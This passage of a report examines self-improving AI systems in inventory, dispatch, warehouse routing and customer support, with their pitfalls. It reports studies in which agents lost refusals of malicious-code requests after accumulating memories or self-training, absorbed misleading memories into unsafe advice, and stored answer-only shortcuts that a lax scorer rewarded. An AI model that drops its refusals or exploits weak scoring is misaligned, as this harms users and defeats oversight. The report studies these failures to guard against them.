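If the target is 128 crates and 70 are in stock or on the way, the software orders 58. If there are already 130, it orders none. The network can set the target only as a weighted sum of five quantities: recent demand, longer-term demand, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast and a constant. It produces the weights, and the software calculates the sum.

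This structure builds in the common-sense rules that a full warehouse needs less new stock and a product that sells well needs more. Without it, the network has to learn both by trial and error. Xie and colleagues trained versions with and without the structure on 50,000 product histories and tested them on 5,000 later ones. Without the structure, the share of days that products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher, and each unit stayed in stock 6.1 days longer.

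They also tested a method that Amazon has adopted, which adjusts the ordering rule directly to reduce the total simulated loss. Compared with Alibaba's method, its best version increased the share of days that products were out of stock by 2.2 percentage points, but held each unit for 2.8 fewer days. Alibaba treats one percentage point of stockouts as equivalent to about two days of stock, so its own method scored better. If it treated a point as equivalent to only one day, the method Amazon adopted would score better. Alibaba's staff set these priorities and the software converts them into the reward, so this is bounded self-improvement in the sense used above.

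Alibaba aims to retrain the network every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. That keeps it current, but the data for a retraining in October contain no example of the previous November's sales. Xie and colleagues report three comparisons from live use:

| Period | What they compared | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products under the new rule with the other 90%, before and after the change | 0.83% reduction in stockout rate; stock held 9.53 days less | Alibaba chose problematic products with a lot of room to improve |
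| April 2025 | The new rule, for all imported and 87% of domestic products, with a simulation of the old rule | Stock held 1 day less for imported and 2 days less for domestic products; no clear difference in stockouts | The old rule ran only in simulation |
| July–August 2025 | Imported products with the same months of 2024 | Time in stock about 20% shorter; stockouts not noticeably worse | Other conditions may also have changed within a year |

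Alibaba estimates from the April results that it needs 350 million yuan less stock, out of an assumed 5 billion, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. By October 2025, the network was placing orders for every combination of product and warehouse that Alibaba manages, more than one million in total.

Together, the comparisons suggest that the learned rule is better than the one it replaced. They are much weaker evidence on whether the system keeps improving. Only the third covers a period in which Alibaba retrained the network, and it compares the results with the previous year's, not with those of an unchanged network. Retraining may have improved the rule or only kept it suited to changing demand.

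#### When the simulator is wrong

The quality of a learned ordering rule depends on the quality of the simulator it learned in. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) describes a rule that earned 23% more reward than a standard ordering rule on past data. In a randomized live trial at a retailer that Xie and colleagues identify as Amazon, it cut inventory by 12%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports a 15.2% cut from the same trial, with no significant change in sales or reward.

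The second paper traces part of the gap to suppliers. The first simulator modelled how long suppliers take to deliver, but they may also send only part of an order or split it into several shipments. The researchers trained a model on purchase orders for 250,000 products to predict how much would arrive and when. They then trained a new ordering rule in a simulator that included this model.

Two more randomized trials followed, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. In the first, the new rule raised reward by 3.5%, sales by 3.4% and inventory by 11.1% compared with the retailer's existing rule. In the second, it raised reward by 2.7%, sales by 1.8% and inventory by 3.3%, although the researchers had expected from simulations that inventory would stay about the same. These trials show that a learned rule can beat a sophisticated existing one in live use, but each tested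 a fixed rule, not a system that kept revising itself.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the evidence for reinforcement learning in inventory management before DeepStock came only from benchmarks, where it matched good conventional rules only after extensive tuning and often lost to specialized ones. The Amazon trials are an exception, and Xie and colleagues also list a deployment at JD.com, another large Chinese retailer.

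### Assigning drivers and couriers

Dispatch means deciding which driver or courier takes which job. Ride-hailing companies can test new dispatch methods quickly because they make a huge number of assignments and learn within minutes whether a driver accepted.

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi tested a system that adds profiles of its users to the information its dispatch software uses. *ProfiLLM* (2026) reports that during a 14-day test in one city, the total value of rides rose by 0.47% and the share of completed requests rose by 0.33%. Cancellations after a driver had accepted fell by 0.31% among both passengers and drivers. In simulation, the value of rides in the same city had risen by 4.02%, more than eight times as much. The researchers had expected a gap, and use the simulator only to find out whether a change helps and which of several changes is best. A company deciding whether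 an update is worth its cost also needs to know the size of the real gain, because a gain of 4% might justify a project that a gain of 0.5% would not.

*GenMatch* (2026) goes further and lets a trained model make the assignments. In live tests, this significantly improved results in every city. A more cautious version, in which the existing dispatch software made the assignments using the new model's predictions, also improved results, but by less. A company reluctant to hand over the decision can get part of the benefit from better predictions alone.

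*Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system for assigning pickups to parcel couriers. A learned model estimates how much one more pickup would lengthen a courier's route, and a conventional rule uses these estimates to choose a courier. The researchers report good results on recorded data from five cities, but such data cannot show how couriers would react to the new assignments.

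### Code written by a language model

The last kind of update replaces the program that makes the decisions. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that rewrote a scheduling rule for Borg, keeps the programs it has scored in a database and uses some of them to prompt its language models for the next variants. Google DeepMind's own paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the new Borg rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

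#### A warehouse in Poland

The logistics company FM Logistic has since used AlphaEvolve in a warehouse with more than 17,700 picking locations. Workers drive through it on electric trucks and collect the items for several orders on each tour. The software groups orders in batches of 16 to keep the tours short.

Klimowicz, of FM Logistic, and Nawalgaria, of Google, describe the project in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (2026). The team gave AlphaEvolve FM Logistic's existing program as a starting point, and a scorer built from 60 recorded tours, or a little over an hour of work. The main goal was to minimize travel per item. The scorer deducted points if a program overloaded a truck, left out an order, assigned the same box twice, let newer orders overtake older ones or took too long to calculate.

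The old program built each tour around the single location where most orders overlapped. The new one starts from areas where many items lie close together. It filters out unsuitable orders with a quick check and calculates exact distances only for the rest. If it cannot fill a truck efficiently, it returns the orders to the pool for a later tour.

Klimowicz and Nawalgaria report that the new program is 10.4% more efficient than the old one and saves over 15,000 kilometers a year. These figures imply that workers previously covered about 144,000 kilometers a year. The annual saving must be a projection, since FM Logistic introduced the program in early 2026 and published the figure in March. The companies' accounts describe no side-by-side trial in the warehouse. Still, the program is in daily use, unlike most code of this kind.

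An hour of records is unlikely to include a rare breakdown or a blocked aisle. In a warehouse, such an event might add a few minutes of driving. FM Logistic is also looking into using AlphaEvolve for road freight, where a similar disruption could make 30 customers wait, as in the depot example.

#### Choosing what to score

Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve. The customer has to provide a working program and a goal, and the goal is often harder to define. FM Logistic told Trans.info (*FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’*) that a score based only on shorter routes would not have been enough, and that the team had to define the warehouse's rules and limits in detail. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve also spent many months discovering constraints they had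 not thought to write down.

A deduction also has to be the right size, because it discourages a bad result without ruling it out. If the depot's scorer counted a late delivery as costing $10 instead of $100, cutting the slack would appear to save $200 a day and cost only $30. A search for better code would eventually find that cut. A limit that must never be broken, such as a van's maximum load, is safer as a separate check that rejects any program that breaks it.

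In a statement published by Google Cloud, a data scientist at the electronics retailer Coolblue says that AlphaEvolve rewrote the company's forecasting program and reduced its error by more than 5% in about 200 rounds. The scorer penalized forecasts that were too low especially heavily, because they lead to empty shelves. This is reasonable, but it can push forecasts upward. If the ordering software then adds its usual safety stock, the company may pay twice for protection against the same shortages.

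#### Whether the best score means the best program

Researchers have tested similar methods on many standard problems. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) applied one to a routing method that repeatedly removes part of a plan and rebuilds it. The rewritten versions beat a carefully tuned original in all 24 comparisons, but 12 of them used problems from the same sets that had guided the rewriting. The other 12 are better evidence that the improvements carry over to new routes, though none of the comparisons involved a real fleet.

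A program can also get the best score partly by luck. *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026) examined programs that choose which part of a large delivery plan to rework next. A language model developed these programs on problems with 500 customers, and the researchers selected the one that scored best on a separate set of problems. On new problems of the same type, the selected program showed no advantage over three existing methods. On another type, it beat one trained model on five of six test sets and a second model on all six, although not every lead was statistically clear.

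The programs ranked second and third in the selection then had better average results than the winner on all seven test sets. A company that kept only the top scorer would have discarded both. It would do better to keep several finalists and compare them on cases not used in the search.

Google and FM Logistic both stress that people can read the new code, and the description of the warehouse program supports this, but readable code is not guaranteed. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) used a language model to develop rules for the order in which a machine should process its jobs. The model improved the rules mostly by adding to them, which made them increasingly hard to interpret, and some rules combined partial scores that had no natural connection. A company that wants code its planners can check may therefore have to accept a simpler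 program with a slightly lower score.

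## Records shaped by the system's own decisions

A company that re-estimates a forecast or retrains a support agent uses records of what happened after the actions its system chose. A depot that stocked 80 crates has no record of how many it would have sold with 120, and a help desk that refused a refund has no record of what would have happened if it had paid. Collecting more records of the same kind does not supply these missing outcomes. Each update also changes the system's actions, and therefore which records are available for the next update.

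### Sales are not demand

When a shop sells out, its sales give only a minimum for how much customers wanted. Statisticians call this censored demand. If a depot has 100 crates, it records sales of 100 whether customers want 100 or 120.

Suppose the depot's planner restores the same stock level every morning, and customers who find the depot empty buy elsewhere. Every few months, long enough for random variation to average out, the planner resets the level to average daily sales since the last change. The first level is 120 crates, which is enough to meet demand on any day, so the average sales of 100 crates equal average demand. The planner then lowers the level to 100. The depot now sells 80 crates on a third of days and 100 on the rest, so average sales fall to 93.3.

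For any stock level s between 80 and 100, the depot sells 80 crates on days of low demand and s on all other days. The next level, s′, is therefore

s′ = (80 + 2s)/3

Each update removes a third of the remaining distance to 80. In the table, the stock level also serves as the forecast, and the error is the average difference between the forecast and recorded sales.

| Stock level | Average recorded sales | Forecast error | Unmet demand per day |
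|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 93.3 | 88.9 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| 88.9 | 85.9 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| 80 (the limit) | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The planner would seem to improve with every update if it were judged by its forecast error. At 80 crates, the forecast matches the records perfectly, but a fifth of the demand goes unmet.

The planner's second mistake is to order exactly what it forecasts. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that a demand forecast is not a decision rule by itself. Even with perfect demand records, a depot that stocked the average would stay at 100 crates and miss 6.7 sales a day. That loss would be constant, whereas the loss from censored records grows.

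Averaging all sales since the beginning only slows the fall towards 80. The number of periods on record has to grow about eightfold to halve the remaining distance. A safety margin can stop the fall. If the planner always adds 10% to average sales, the level settles at about 104 crates, still short of the 110 that a 10% margin over true demand would give. A margin based on how much recorded sales vary doesn't help a depot that has already reached 80, because the depot sells the same amount every day and the margin is therefore zero. An ordering rule trained by reinforcement learning has the same problem if the company fills its simulator with past sales instead of past demand.

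### The spiral-down effect

Airlines had a related problem long before language models. An airline that sells the same seats at a discount and at full fare has to reserve a number of them, called the protection level, for customers who will pay full fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes how full-fare sales, protection levels and revenue can fall systematically over time when the airline makes wrong assumptions about its customers.

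Some airline customers would pay full fare but take a discount ticket if they can get one. When the airline offers more discount seats, these customers buy them, and full-fare sales drop. The forecasting software counts the drop as weaker demand for full-fare tickets and reserves fewer seats for full-fare passengers on the next flight. More discount tickets then go on sale, and the cycle repeats.

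An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), works through an example. A plane has 100 seats, a full-fare ticket costs 1 and a discount ticket costs 0.7. On average, 50 customers who want only discount tickets arrive first, followed by 50 flexible customers and then 50 who will buy only full-fare tickets. The airline's model leaves out the flexible group and assumes 75 customers of each of the other two kinds. The airline sets the protection level with a standard formula, Littlewood's rule:

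P(full-fare demand ≤ protection level) = 1 − discount fare/full fare = 0.3

With the airline's original model, the rule reserves 70 seats. Reserving 95 would be best, but selling 30 discount and 70 full-fare tickets still brings in 91. Kleywegt and colleagues then let the airline update the protection level from its own full-fare sales, starting at 100 reserved seats. In simulation, the level fell over many flights to zero, the worst possible value. With no seats reserved, nearly every ticket sells at the discount and the flight brings in about 70, less than the airline would have earned by keeping its original model.

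The depot could solve its problem by counting the customers who left empty-handed. But Kleywegt and colleagues show that the airline's spiral can occur even if it also counts customers who arrive after the plane is full, because its records still don't show which discount buyers would have paid more. In their analysis, Littlewood's rule is right if no customers are flexible, all discount customers book first, and the airline observes all full-fare demand. The first condition is unlikely to hold in a supermarket that puts a discounted brand next to a full-price one.

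### Estimating lost sales and exploring

To estimate lost sales, the depot first has to know when it ran out of stock. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* lists stock on hand among the variables companies should record for training. With that record, the planner can mark the sales figure for each sold-out day as a minimum for demand.

The planner must not discard the sold-out days. At a stock level of 100, crates are left over only when demand is 80, so the average of the remaining days would immediately be 80. Instead, the planner has to add an allowance for the missing sales. Here the right allowance is 10 crates per sold-out day, since customers want 100 crates on half of those days and 120 on the other half. But the records would look the same if customers wanted 200 crates on the busiest days, so the planner has to get the figure from an assumption or from other data.

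The time at which the stock ran out can help the depot estimate the sales it missed. If the depot is open for 12 hours and sells its 100 crates in the first 10, it was selling 10 an hour and would probably have sold 120 with enough stock. The estimate is wrong if most customers come in the morning. It also overstates the loss if some customers who found the depot empty came back the next day, because the depot then counts their demand twice.

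The other remedy is exploration, which means taking an action other than the one that currently looks best, to learn from the result. The depot could normally stock 80 crates but stock 120 on one day in ten. It should choose those days at random, because a manager who raised the stock only before expected rushes would learn about rushes but not about ordinary days.

If the planner mixes these test days with the other days and stocks the overall average, the level rises from 80 to only 85 crates, because there are nine censored days for every test day. If it estimates demand from the test days alone, its estimate approaches the true average of 100 crates, but slowly. After 300 days it has 30 test days, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3 crates.

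Each test day leaves an average of 20 crates unsold, or 600 over the 300 days. If the goods keep, the depot pays only for storage, but it has to throw away unsold strawberries. In this example the depot also sells an average of 20 more crates on a test day than on a normal day, so the tests may well pay for themselves. But the depot can't know this in advance, and if demand were 80 every day, each test would leave 40 crates unsold and add no sales.

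Exploration is more awkward when it involves testing on customers. The help desk could learn more about its refusals by paying a random selection of refunds that its rules forbid, but it would then treat identical customers differently and break its own rules. It can explore more safely by varying which conversations it checks. Keeta's inspection of its food-delivery agent, described earlier, includes some conversations that look harmless. Jiang and colleagues explain that the confirmed verdicts become examples for the model that ranks conversations by suspicion. If Keeta inspected only the most suspicious ones, that model would keep learning from its own choices, which would entrench its existing bias. Including the others uses some of Keeta's limited inspection capacity on conversations that mostly turn out to be fine.

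### Missing and misleading ratings

For a support agent, the equivalent of an unrecorded sale is a rating that a customer never left. Suppose the help desk's agent solves the customer's problem in 7,000 of its 10,000 daily conversations. One in ten of those customers leaves a rating, and all 700 ratings are good. Most of the other 3,000 customers give up and close the window, and only 60 of the 3,000 (2%) leave a bad rating. About 92% of the help desk's ratings are then good, although the agent solved 70% of the cases.

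Now an update makes the agent ask so many questions that it solves only 6,500 cases, and only 1% of the customers it failed stay long enough to complain. The agent gets 650 good ratings and 35 bad ones, or 95% good. Its score has risen even though the service got worse and nobody tried to manipulate the score.

Records can also count customers who gave up as customers the company served. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies people who write to a company, wait for a human employee and leave without closing the chat. The employee eventually answers and gets no reply, so the record looks just like that of a customer who got a useful answer and didn't say thank you. To the researchers' knowledge, every company counts both kinds of customer as served, which inflates its measures of quality.

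Across 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations were ambiguous in this way, with an average of 22%. These figures are upper limits on silent departures, since some of the silent customers did get their answer. To find out how many, Castellanos and colleagues trained a model to classify conversations from a US telecommunications company, based partly on their text. The model classified about half of the ambiguous conversations, or 12.6% of all conversations, as silent departures. Counting only customers who closed the chat would therefore have missed 71.3% of those who gave up waiting.

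The study concerns queues for human employees. An AI agent that answers at once has no queue, but customers it hands off may have to wait in one, and customers can also leave silently after a useless answer. ByteDance's Vigil keeps a knowledge entry if nobody returns to the topic, so it would count some of these departures as successes.

Castellanos and colleagues advise against stopping customers from writing while they wait. A ban would make a company's records clearer, because any message would prove that the customer was still there. But customers who wrote while waiting were willing to wait 2.83 times as long, and employees then served them in 13.2% less time. The researchers recommend classifying the conversations afterwards instead, which leaves the service unchanged but introduces the classifier's own errors.

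Jiang and colleagues found at Keeta that the ratings that do arrive may be about the courier or the food rather than the agent. Keeta therefore compares its own model with GPT-5.4 on customers served during the same period. Late couriers on a rainy evening should lower both models' ratings, so the difference between the ratings is more informative than either rating alone.

Keeta measures satisfaction as the share of ratings with four or five stars. The model trained only by imitation scored 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4. The first update reduced confirmed bad cases in simulation, but the satisfaction gap widened to 8.0 points. The last two versions scored 0.3 and 1.7 points above GPT-5.4, though neither lead is statistically significant. If customers liked both models equally, a difference of at least 1.7 points would still occur by chance about 47% of the time.

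With so few ratings, a breakdown by topic is even less reliable. The newest model did 5.9 points better than GPT-5.4 on complaints about food quality and 3.3 points worse on refunds, but Jiang and colleagues call such differences only indicative. Serving both models at the same time also doesn't correct for missing ratings. If one model drives away more dissatisfied customers before they rate it, that model can still get the better score.

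The help desk could avoid both problems by having employees read a random sample of conversations, rated or not. Reading 100 a day, at five minutes each, would take a little over eight hours, or roughly one full-time job. If the agent solves 70% of cases, one day's sample would estimate that rate to within about 9 percentage points, and a week's to within about 3.4. This works only if the employees can tell from the record whether the agent solved the problem.

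### How an update reaches the suppliers

The depot's decisions also shape its supplier's records, because the supplier sees the depot's orders but not what customers buy. Orders usually vary more than the sales behind them, and the variation tends to grow with each step up the supply chain. This is called the bullwhip effect.

A forecast that keeps adapting is enough to cause it. Let L be the lead time, the number of days an order takes to arrive, and let p be the number of past days that the planner averages. The planner aims for a total stock, on hand and on the way, of L times average demand plus a fixed safety stock. Each day it orders what customers took the day before, plus any change in this target. When a new day enters the average, the oldest one drops out, so the average changes by the difference between the two divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. This gives

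order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p days earlier

If each day's demand is independent of the others, the variances of the two terms add up:

variance of orders / variance of demand = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) derives this expression as a lower bound, because orders can vary even more if the planner also recalculates its safety stock from recent forecast errors. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) derives an exact formula for the more general case, in which each day's demand depends partly on the previous day's.

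With a lead time of two days and a ten-day average, the variance of the planner's orders is 1.48 times that of customer demand. If an update shortens the average to four days, the ratio rises to 2.5. For example, if customers want 100 crates every day except for a single day of 120, the planner with the ten-day average orders 124 crates in response, then 96 ten days later, when the busy day drops out of the average. The planner with the four-day average orders 130 and, four days later, 90. If the supplier treats these orders as its own demand and uses the same rule, the variance of the supplier's orders is 2.3 times that of customer demand with ten-day averages and 7.4 times with four-day averages.

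The formula describes one retailer with one supplier, a constant lead time and a moving average as the forecast. It assumes that customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery instead of buying elsewhere, and that the retailer can return surplus stock. It also assumes that average demand is stable, so the shorter window has no advantage. In practice demand shifts, and a planner that detects the change sooner may be worth the extra variation.

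The depot's records show only one side of this trade-off. If the planner chooses p by looking at the depot's own shortages and leftovers, it ignores the supplier's overtime and half-empty trucks. A supplier with its own self-improving planner would then fit its forecasts to swings that the depot's software had created. Steady orders can also hide a problem. The depot that has slid down to 80 crates sells and orders exactly 80 every day, so its supplier has no reason to suspect that customers want more.

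### Language-model agents in a supply chain

Researchers have begun to test what happens when language models place the orders. They mostly use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next company up the chain, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each role to a language-model agent and ran 25-week games 30 times per model, with the same customer demand every time. With no special preparation, agents using GPT-5 mini had average costs 33% below those of student teams, and agents using Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% below. But the same agents facing the same demand could produce very different results:

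| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern the agent bullwhip. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed from one game to the next, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely, and the differences grew over the weeks. Demand was identical in every game, so it can't explain them. A supplier's records can therefore contain variation both from customers and from the chance behaviour of the agents further down the chain, and the supplier can't separate the two using the orders alone.

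Long and colleagues tried to remove the effect of chance by asking the model for 10 or 100 answers per decision and taking the most common one, but the orders varied about as much as before. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. For example, a model may order too much in response to a backlog or fail to count crates already on the way, and asking it again repeats the mistake.

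Capping each agent's orders at a fixed budget worked better. It cut average costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 41% with Llama 4 Maverick and 3% with Qwen-3 4B. An agent that ran short could no longer place a panic order large enough to disrupt the agents upstream.

A second experiment suggests that language models may be the wrong tool for this decision. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a version of the game in which demand is random but follows a known, fixed distribution, so players have no reason to react to a busy week. The variance of orders still grew along the chain, with reported increases of 74% to 82%. The stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, showed nearly the same amplification as the weaker ones. Two conventional reinforcement-learning methods also produced a significant bullwhip effect.

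A simple formula that adjusts its stock target to recent demand showed no statistically significant amplification of swings in demand. The researchers count this against the formula because they wanted a stand-in for human behaviour, but a company would see it as an advantage. The result doesn't contradict Chen, Drezner and colleagues, who found amplification for a retailer that also averages recent demand, because this formula caps the size of each order and a test without a significant result can still miss a small effect.

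The two experiments gave conflicting results on which information the companies should share. Jiang, Hong and colleagues told every agent the stock and backlog of the others, and order variance fell with all four models. Long and colleagues found that data on stock often made the bullwhip effect worse. Giving their agents the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week history with an analysis of its ups and downs helped an older model further, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. The experiments used different models, and in the first, each agent minimised its own costs rather than the whole chain's. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

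None of these agents made lasting changes to itself between games. Long and colleagues did test one such change by training a model with reinforcement learning on the results of simulated games. They report that this reduced average costs and extreme orders more than any other measure, but the training reward used the combined costs of all four companies. A real depot records only its own costs, so it would have to persuade its suppliers to share theirs before it could train an agent this way.

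## Damage that builds up over many updates

A release test usually compares a candidate with the version it would replace, so it can miss small losses that add up over many updates. Suppose the help desk updates its agent every week, and each new version grants 1% of the forbidden refund requests that the previous version refused. In a test with 200 such requests, the first update would let two more through, which looks like chance. After a year, the agent would refuse only 0.99^52, or about 59%, of the requests it refused at the start. The help desk would notice the decline much sooner if it also compared each candidate with the original version.

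Other damage starts with a single record that seems harmless. It grows because later updates reuse the record, or because the conditions that made it true have changed.

### Lessons stretched too far

A stored lesson usually leaves out part of the case it came from. If the help desk refunds a customer whose parcel never arrived, its agent may note that missing deliveries get a full refund. The note fits that customer but not one who signed for a parcel and then found an accessory missing. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in a test of how language models use misleading memories.

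Eighteen of the 108 questions in the main part of the test concern customer service, and the others cover fields such as health, finance and food safety. In one case, a lesson about seven-day returns leads the model to tell a customer that shops will typically take back shoes scuffed by outdoor wear. In another, the model draws on memories of small refunds to propose approving every dispute under 15 to 20 yuan (two or three dollars) without investigation. Stretched lessons can also hurt customers, as when the model turns a forum post claiming that people who return many purchases are cheats into a rule that automatically refuses certain refunds to any account with a return rate above 15%.

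For each question, a language model wrote a set of correct and misleading memories, and a second model and human reviewers checked them. The misleading ones were mostly accurate but left out a condition or warning. The model under test answered three related questions in a row, and each answer was added to its memory before the next question. In a second version of the test, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. A judge model decided which answers were unsafe.

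Memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unsafe answers on the first question from 27% to 67%. But the errors did not build up on their own. Averaged over nine models, the share of unsafe answers was 76% on the first question, 78% on the second and 75% on the third. With the biased user, it rose from 76% to 84% and then 86%. This matters for a help desk that learns from ratings, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund is likely to leave a good rating.

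These percentages don't measure how often a real memory misleads an agent, because the researchers filled the memories with misleading entries on purpose. In some of the customer-service questions, the model is also advising a shopper rather than acting for the shop.

In another 83 tasks, the models had tools and records of earlier work. The researchers also ran two of the models without memory, and those two did about as badly without it as with it, so memory can't explain most of those failures. Two averages in the paper's text are about four points lower than its results table supports, but the comparison between biased and neutral feedback holds with either set of figures.

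### Lost refusals

An agent can also lose a behaviour that its lessons don't cover. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of software repair and then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the strategies, the agent refused 159 of them (99.4%). With them, it refused 87 (54.4%), and the number of successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

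The researchers suspect that the agent relied on past experience without considering whether it fitted the new request. When they told it to treat memories only as references and decide for itself, it refused 107 requests, recovering 20 of the 72 lost refusals.

Training can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested four models that had trained themselves on coding problems they had generated. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models refused about a third of requests for malicious code before training, but only 0.6% and 5% afterwards. The training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a company could not have prevented the loss by filtering out harmful examples. Extra safety training for one of the models recovered about three quarters of its loss on the standard set.

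The decline during training was gradual, but a single new note in memory can change an agent's behaviour at once, for instance a note at the help desk that refunds bring good ratings. A company therefore has to watch for both gradual and sudden changes.

None of these experiments measured refusals in a support agent. A model learns to refuse malware requests during its original training, whereas a help desk agent's refusals mostly come from company rules that it reads in every conversation. Rereading the rules each time may make those refusals harder to weaken. But the coding agent's strategies were also only text in its input, and they were enough to weaken trained behaviour. Unlike lessons about fixing software, which have little to do with malware, a help desk agent's lessons are closely related to the requests it has to refuse. For example, a memory full of successful refunds bears directly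 on the next refund request.

In customer support, the simulation accuracy of Keeta's food-delivery agent held up through all five updates, so repeated training need not cause a collapse. This score counts forbidden actions as failures but doesn't count refusals separately. The same project also produced a clear case of forgetting. When Jiang and colleagues tried preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one given answer over another, the agent began handing customers to human employees immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Any test would catch a loss that large, but the help desk is more likely to miss one that affects a single kind of request, such as requests for another customer's address.

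### Results that depend on chance and order

Two copies of the same agent can learn different lessons from the same work, because chance affects which tasks each copy solves and each saves lessons from its own results. Later decisions depend on those lessons, so an early chance result can affect hundreds of tasks.

Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce measured this effect for two memory methods in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). Agent Workflow Memory stores routines from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from both successes and failures. The researchers ran each method three times on tasks done in a web browser. After each task, they gave the memory software the benchmark's own score instead of a judge model's verdict, which they had found unreliable. The benchmark's score was sometimes wrong too.

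On 180 tasks with a software-development site, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across both memory methods and all groups of tasks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. The largest gap was 10.4 points, but that was only five tasks in a group of 48. The evidence that memory increases random variation is weaker for two other models, where variation rose in 7 of 12 comparisons for one and 5 of 12 for the other. All three models varied a lot from run to run, even where memory did not add to the variation.

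The order of the tasks mattered more. The researchers ran the tasks in their usual order and in two random orders, with these average success rates:

| Tasks and memory method | No memory | Usual order | Random order 1 | Random order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
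| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |

WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on websites such as shops and maps, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that involve pictures. In WebArena's usual order, the easy tasks come first. An agent without memory solves about 75% of the early ones and fewer than 40% of many later ones. This order lets an agent learn from easy tasks before it faces hard ones, but a help desk cannot choose the order in which customers bring their problems. Even in the usual order, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points was not statistically significant, including after three more runs. In random order, it scored an average of 4.5 points lower than an agent without memory.

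ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory on VisualWebArena in every order, so the loss is not universal. On WebArena, one random order left the agent below its result without memory when it used two other models, by 3.6 points with one and 1 point with the other.

The tasks closest to customer support were 45 jobs that service employees do in customer-management software. Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate on these from 28.1% to 34.1%, while ReasoningBank lowered it to 21.5%. Each change amounts to about three tasks, which is too few to base a choice of method on. The agents also did not talk to customers.

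#### How one shortcut spreads

Ye and colleagues read some of the memories to find out what had gone wrong. In the map tasks, the website sometimes failed to load a route. The agent then calculated the straight-line distance between the two places and multiplied it by a factor such as 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. Using this estimate, it correctly answered that a car could get from Pittsburgh's airport to a university in the city within an hour. The scorer checked only the answer, so the agent stored the shortcut as a reliable method. Runs discovered the shortcut by chance, but the earlier a run did so, the more often the agent used it later.

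At the depot, the same shortcut could go wrong wherever there is a river. A customer might live 5 kilometers away in a straight line but 20 kilometers by the nearest bridge. The shortcut estimates the trip at 6.5 kilometers, or 13 minutes at 30 kilometers an hour, but the van needs 40 minutes. The planner could use the shortcut successfully for weeks before anyone across the river placed an order.

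False failures can be just as harmful. In one shopping task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00, but the scorer accepted only "0". The agent tried to explain its supposed failure and stored the advice to search for purchases under other accounts. If a help desk recorded a correct refusal as a failure, its agent might learn a similar lesson and start looking through accounts that the customer never mentioned.

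The researchers tried to prevent such lessons by giving the memory software the scoring rules, the website's error messages and a clear statement of what the agent could and could not do. In the first random order, this raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still about two points below that of the agent without memory.

A company usually sees only one history of its agent, so it can't tell whether that history was lucky. It can find out by having several copies of the agent replay the same recorded cases in different orders, with each copy building its own memory. This need not be expensive. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for one run of all 812 WebArena tasks without memory, and expected memory to add little to the cost.

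### Lessons that outlive the rules

A lesson that was correct when the agent learned it can be wrong a month later. Say the help desk shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. Its records contain many refunds that were rightly paid on day 20, and an agent trained on those records may keep paying such refunds.

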